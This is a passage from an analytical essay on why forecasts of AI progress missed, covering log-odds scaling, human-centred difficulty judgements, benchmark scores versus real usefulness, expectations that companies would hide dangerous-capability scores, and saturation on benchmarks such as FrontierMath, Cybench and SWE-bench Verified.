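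Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had recorded low growth assumptions even before the trend changed. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their figures with those Epoch AI used in a model of when AI will transform the economy. Superforecasters' answers implied that AI methods become 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, and experts' answers implied 1.4 to 1.7 times, while Epoch AI used 1.6 to 4.5. But even with the participants' own inputs, the model produced more aggressive timelines than they had predicted, so low growth assumptions can't fully explain their caution.

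Several forecasts for 2025 overestimated progress, so not every forecaster expected a slowdown. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was slower than the AI 2027 scenario had assumed. Greenblatt had thought that METR's 50% horizon might reach eight hours by about August 2025, but it grew more slowly. People who answered AI Digest's survey just after the o3 announcement guessed too high on FrontierMath. For predictions about 2026, there is good evidence that many forecasters gave too little weight to the faster trend, but it comes from several people reacting to the same acceleration.

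### Treating percentage points as equal steps

A given improvement in a model usually raises its score most when the score is near 50%, and less near 0% or 100%. Forecasters who expect scores to rise by the same number of points each year are therefore likely to guess too low on new benchmarks, where progress is about to speed up, and too high on nearly solved ones.

Todd says a second mistake was not fully appreciating that, if progress is steady on a log scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. The misses on MATH in 2022 and LiveCodeBench Pro fit this explanation, because both forecasts began from very low scores. The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified also fits, because scores there were already high.

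Straight-line extrapolation doesn't explain some other results. Cybench was the survey's largest benchmark miss in percentage points, but its score started at 35%, where a straight line differs little from a log-odds curve. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents justified high forecasts by saying that scores were on the steep part of an S-shaped curve, so they were not extrapolating in a straight line. Cotra allowed for slower gains near the top when predicting FrontierMath scores for 2026, but still guessed too low.

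Forecasts on new benchmarks could also have been low because forecasters expected a return to the older trend. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then, but this doesn't show which correction helped. An organiser could find out by randomly assigning half the forecasters to see a graph of past scores in percentage points and the other half to see the same scores in log-odds. If thinking in points causes errors, the two groups' forecasts should differ most on benchmarks where scores are near 0% or 100%.

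### Judging difficulty by human standards

AI can be very good at tasks people find hard and surprisingly bad at tasks they find trivial, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Forecasters who judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people are therefore likely to underestimate AI in advanced mathematics and overestimate it in everyday work.

The problems that people find hardest are not always the hardest for AI. According to the post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, solved 20% of FrontierMath's problems when given eight attempts, and 32% when it could also run code. These problems take experts hours or days. Yet to the author's knowledge, the model could not solve any recent problem from the math Olympiad for school students.

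AI systems can also fail at everyday tasks that people find easy. Wiblin describes a test in which an AI system ran a real café in Stockholm. It found electricity and broadband suppliers and managed two baristas, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. This shows that how hard a task is for people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. It doesn't show that forecasters relied on that guide, because there are no recorded predictions for the café.

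Some written reasons do show forecasters relying on this assumption. Mayland acknowledged the risk for the Millennium problems. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI found that people with low forecasts for OSWorld tended to think its tasks required an understanding of images, which language models lacked. They had assumed that an AI would have to do the tasks as a person does, by looking at a screen and clicking. But an AI can do many of them by typing commands, without looking at the screen, and Epoch AI suspects that few respondents knew this.

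The same assumption can make a forecast too high. According to Epoch AI's analysis, its author expected in May 2025 that the FrontierMath record would be clearly above 50% by the end of the year. In retrospect, the author considers 75%, the share of problems at undergraduate or graduate level, a not unreasonable forecast for that time. The actual score was 40.7%. The author concluded that these levels do not neatly separate what AI can solve from what it can't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

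Forecasters can still learn something from how hard a problem is for humans. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and that they solved problems at the easier levels more often than those at the harder ones.

The ease of checking an answer may be a better guide. In 2026, Greenblatt compared METR's standard software tasks with tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt had expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on the easily checked tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times. Redwood Research gives two reasons. Companies can train a model on such tasks automatically, and the model can write its own tests while it works and keep correcting its mistakes. Greenblatt had not properly allowed for both effects.

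Greenblatt therefore knew that checking mattered but underestimated how much. Forecasters can also know that checking matters and still get the timing wrong. Wiblin had once expected a renaissance in AI mathematics because mathematical work gives clear feedback. In July 2026, Wiblin wrote that this had not happened, "at least not yet". OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof two months later.

### Assuming that a high score means useful help

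Forecasters who assume that a model with a high test score must be equally helpful in practice will overestimate how much it helps its users. In both the laboratory trial and METR's trial of programmers, forecasters predicted a clear benefit that the trial did not find.

One reason is that a test can give credit for work that isn't good enough to use. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog cites a METR finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The reader also says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon falls from about 50 minutes to about 8 when maintainers, rather than a program, judge its work.

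Another reason is that tests usually consist of separate, well-defined tasks. Wiblin compares two tests of office work. On GDPval, which has specific tasks from 44 professions, AI graders prefer a human professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which has month-long projects with thousands of disorganised files, Fable completes every part of a task only about 3% of the time. Someone who had seen only the first result could easily expect too much of AI in an office.

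But it is unclear whether the forecasters in the two trials made this mistake. The programmers were experts in their own projects, and the outside forecasters could draw on earlier trials of AI coding tools, so neither group needed to reason from benchmarks. The laboratory forecasters also had to guess how hard the procedures were for novices.

Other forecasters rejected the assumption that test scores reflect practical ability. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), both experts and superforecasters said that a superhuman score on RE-Bench would tell them little about whether AI research would speed up. LEAP's panelists expected a long gap between high scores on FrontierMath and a solution to a famous open problem, but the two came in the same year. Forecasters may have overestimated the connection between test scores and practical ability in the two trials, but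 they underestimated it in mathematics, so they do not seem to have one general belief about it.

### Expecting companies to hide alarming scores

Many respondents to AI Digest's survey thought AI companies would avoid reporting a high score on Cybench because it would suggest dangerous hacking ability and bring unwelcome attention. This belief should lower forecasts on tests of dangerous abilities but not on tests of harmless ones. Cybench was indeed the largest benchmark miss, and respondents also gave too low a probability to a "high" rating for biological and chemical risk.

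The belief was wrong in these cases. Anthropic published the winning Cybench score itself. OpenAI raised two of its risk ratings soon after the survey, and it said in a document on its Deep Research system, quoted by AI Digest, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Companies also can't always keep a score secret, because governments test their models too. The US government had already measured a score of 45% on Cybench for OpenAI's o1.

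A different explanation is that respondents saw a starting value of 35% rather than that 45%. The median forecast of 62% roughly tripled the odds implied by 35%. Tripling the odds from 45% would have given 71% and reduced the miss from 20 points to 11. Another likely cause, according to Epoch AI, is that some respondents wrote that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating the past trend.

At least one forecaster had considered a score near 80% possible. According to Redwood Research, Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, especially for easily checked programming tasks, and thought such progress might bring Cybench to 75–80% by about August. The actual record reached 82% by the end of the year. However, Greenblatt described this scenario in retrospect, so the description is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded at the time.

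Respondents wrote about companies' reluctance before the outcome was known, so we can be confident that some of them expected it, but we can't tell how much it lowered their forecasts. To measure that, a survey would have to ask separately for the highest score any model could achieve and the highest score anyone would publish.

### Expecting a quick climb to the ceiling

Benchmark scores often rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off near the maximum. A forecaster who sees a score rising quickly may expect it to be close to the maximum within a year. If forecasters hold this expectation too strongly, their forecasts will be too high for benchmarks already past the halfway point.

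SWE-bench Verified is the main example. According to Epoch AI, respondents predicted high scores for three reasons: its tasks suited reasoning models, companies worked hard to improve their results on it, and scores tend to reach the ceiling soon after they start to climb steeply. Epoch AI thinks all three are broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the record stopped at 80.9%. It says the miss may have been due to chance and advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much because of it.

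People could also have reached the same forecast without any special belief about ceilings. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used statistical trends to predict that the best AI agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026, close to the median of 88% among the survey's 378 respondents. Since both forecasts missed by nearly the same amount, the cause may be that progress on this benchmark departed from its trend, not that people misunderstood how benchmarks behave.

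Forecasters who expected FrontierMath scores to climb quickly in 2025 were too optimistic, but the score then rose from 40% to 94% in nine months. Epoch AI had estimated that less than 70% of the problems were within reach of the models available in October 2025. This estimate may have been correct for those models, but it would have been a poor guide to the next year's models.

The high forecasts may also reflect an overreaction to recent news. Epoch AI's analysis reports that its author updated too much on o3's FrontierMath score, and respondents who answered after the announcement seem to have done the same. If recent news is the cause, forecasts made months after a big jump should be more accurate than those made within days of one. Organisers could test this by collecting dated forecasts throughout the year.

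### Do people underrate scores and overrate usefulness?

A popular summary of these errors is that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate how useful it is. It fits some of the main results but not others:

| Result | Forecasts were | Fits the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and MMLU, 2022 | Too low | Yes |
| AI against expert teams on a virology test, 2025 | Too low | Yes |
| Cybench and OSWorld, 2025 | Too low | Yes |
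| FrontierMath, 2025 | About right | No |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | Too high | No |
| FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, forecasts for later years | Too low so far | Yes |
| Novices' success in a laboratory with AI | Too high | Yes |
| Programmers' speed with AI, early 2025 | Too high | Yes |
| AI companies' revenue, 2025 | Too low | No |

Cotra's own predictions for 2025 showed the opposite pattern from the one in the summary. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports having been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, and calls this "the reverse of the conventional wisdom".

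The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a related suggestion that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. That seems too generous. Only the revenue question comes close to measuring usefulness, because the risk ratings concern danger and the poll concerns public opinion. Even people who expected very fast progress underestimated revenue.

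Revenue is imperfect evidence of usefulness. Wiblin argues that customers would not spend tens of billions of dollars on something useless, and reports that Anthropic charges much more than its models cost to run. But revenue also depends on how many people pay, whereas the trials measured how much AI helped each person. A forecaster could therefore overestimate how much AI helps each user and still underestimate revenue by expecting too few customers. The trials also tested models from the first half of 2025, and much of the revenue growth came later, from better models.

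Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on practical effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. A shortage of data should produce large errors in both directions, so it fits the practical results better than a general tendency to overrate usefulness would. But it doesn't explain the revenue miss very well, because companies' past revenue was at least roughly known. It better explains the misses on the trials, where forecasters had few or no similar earlier experiments to learn from.
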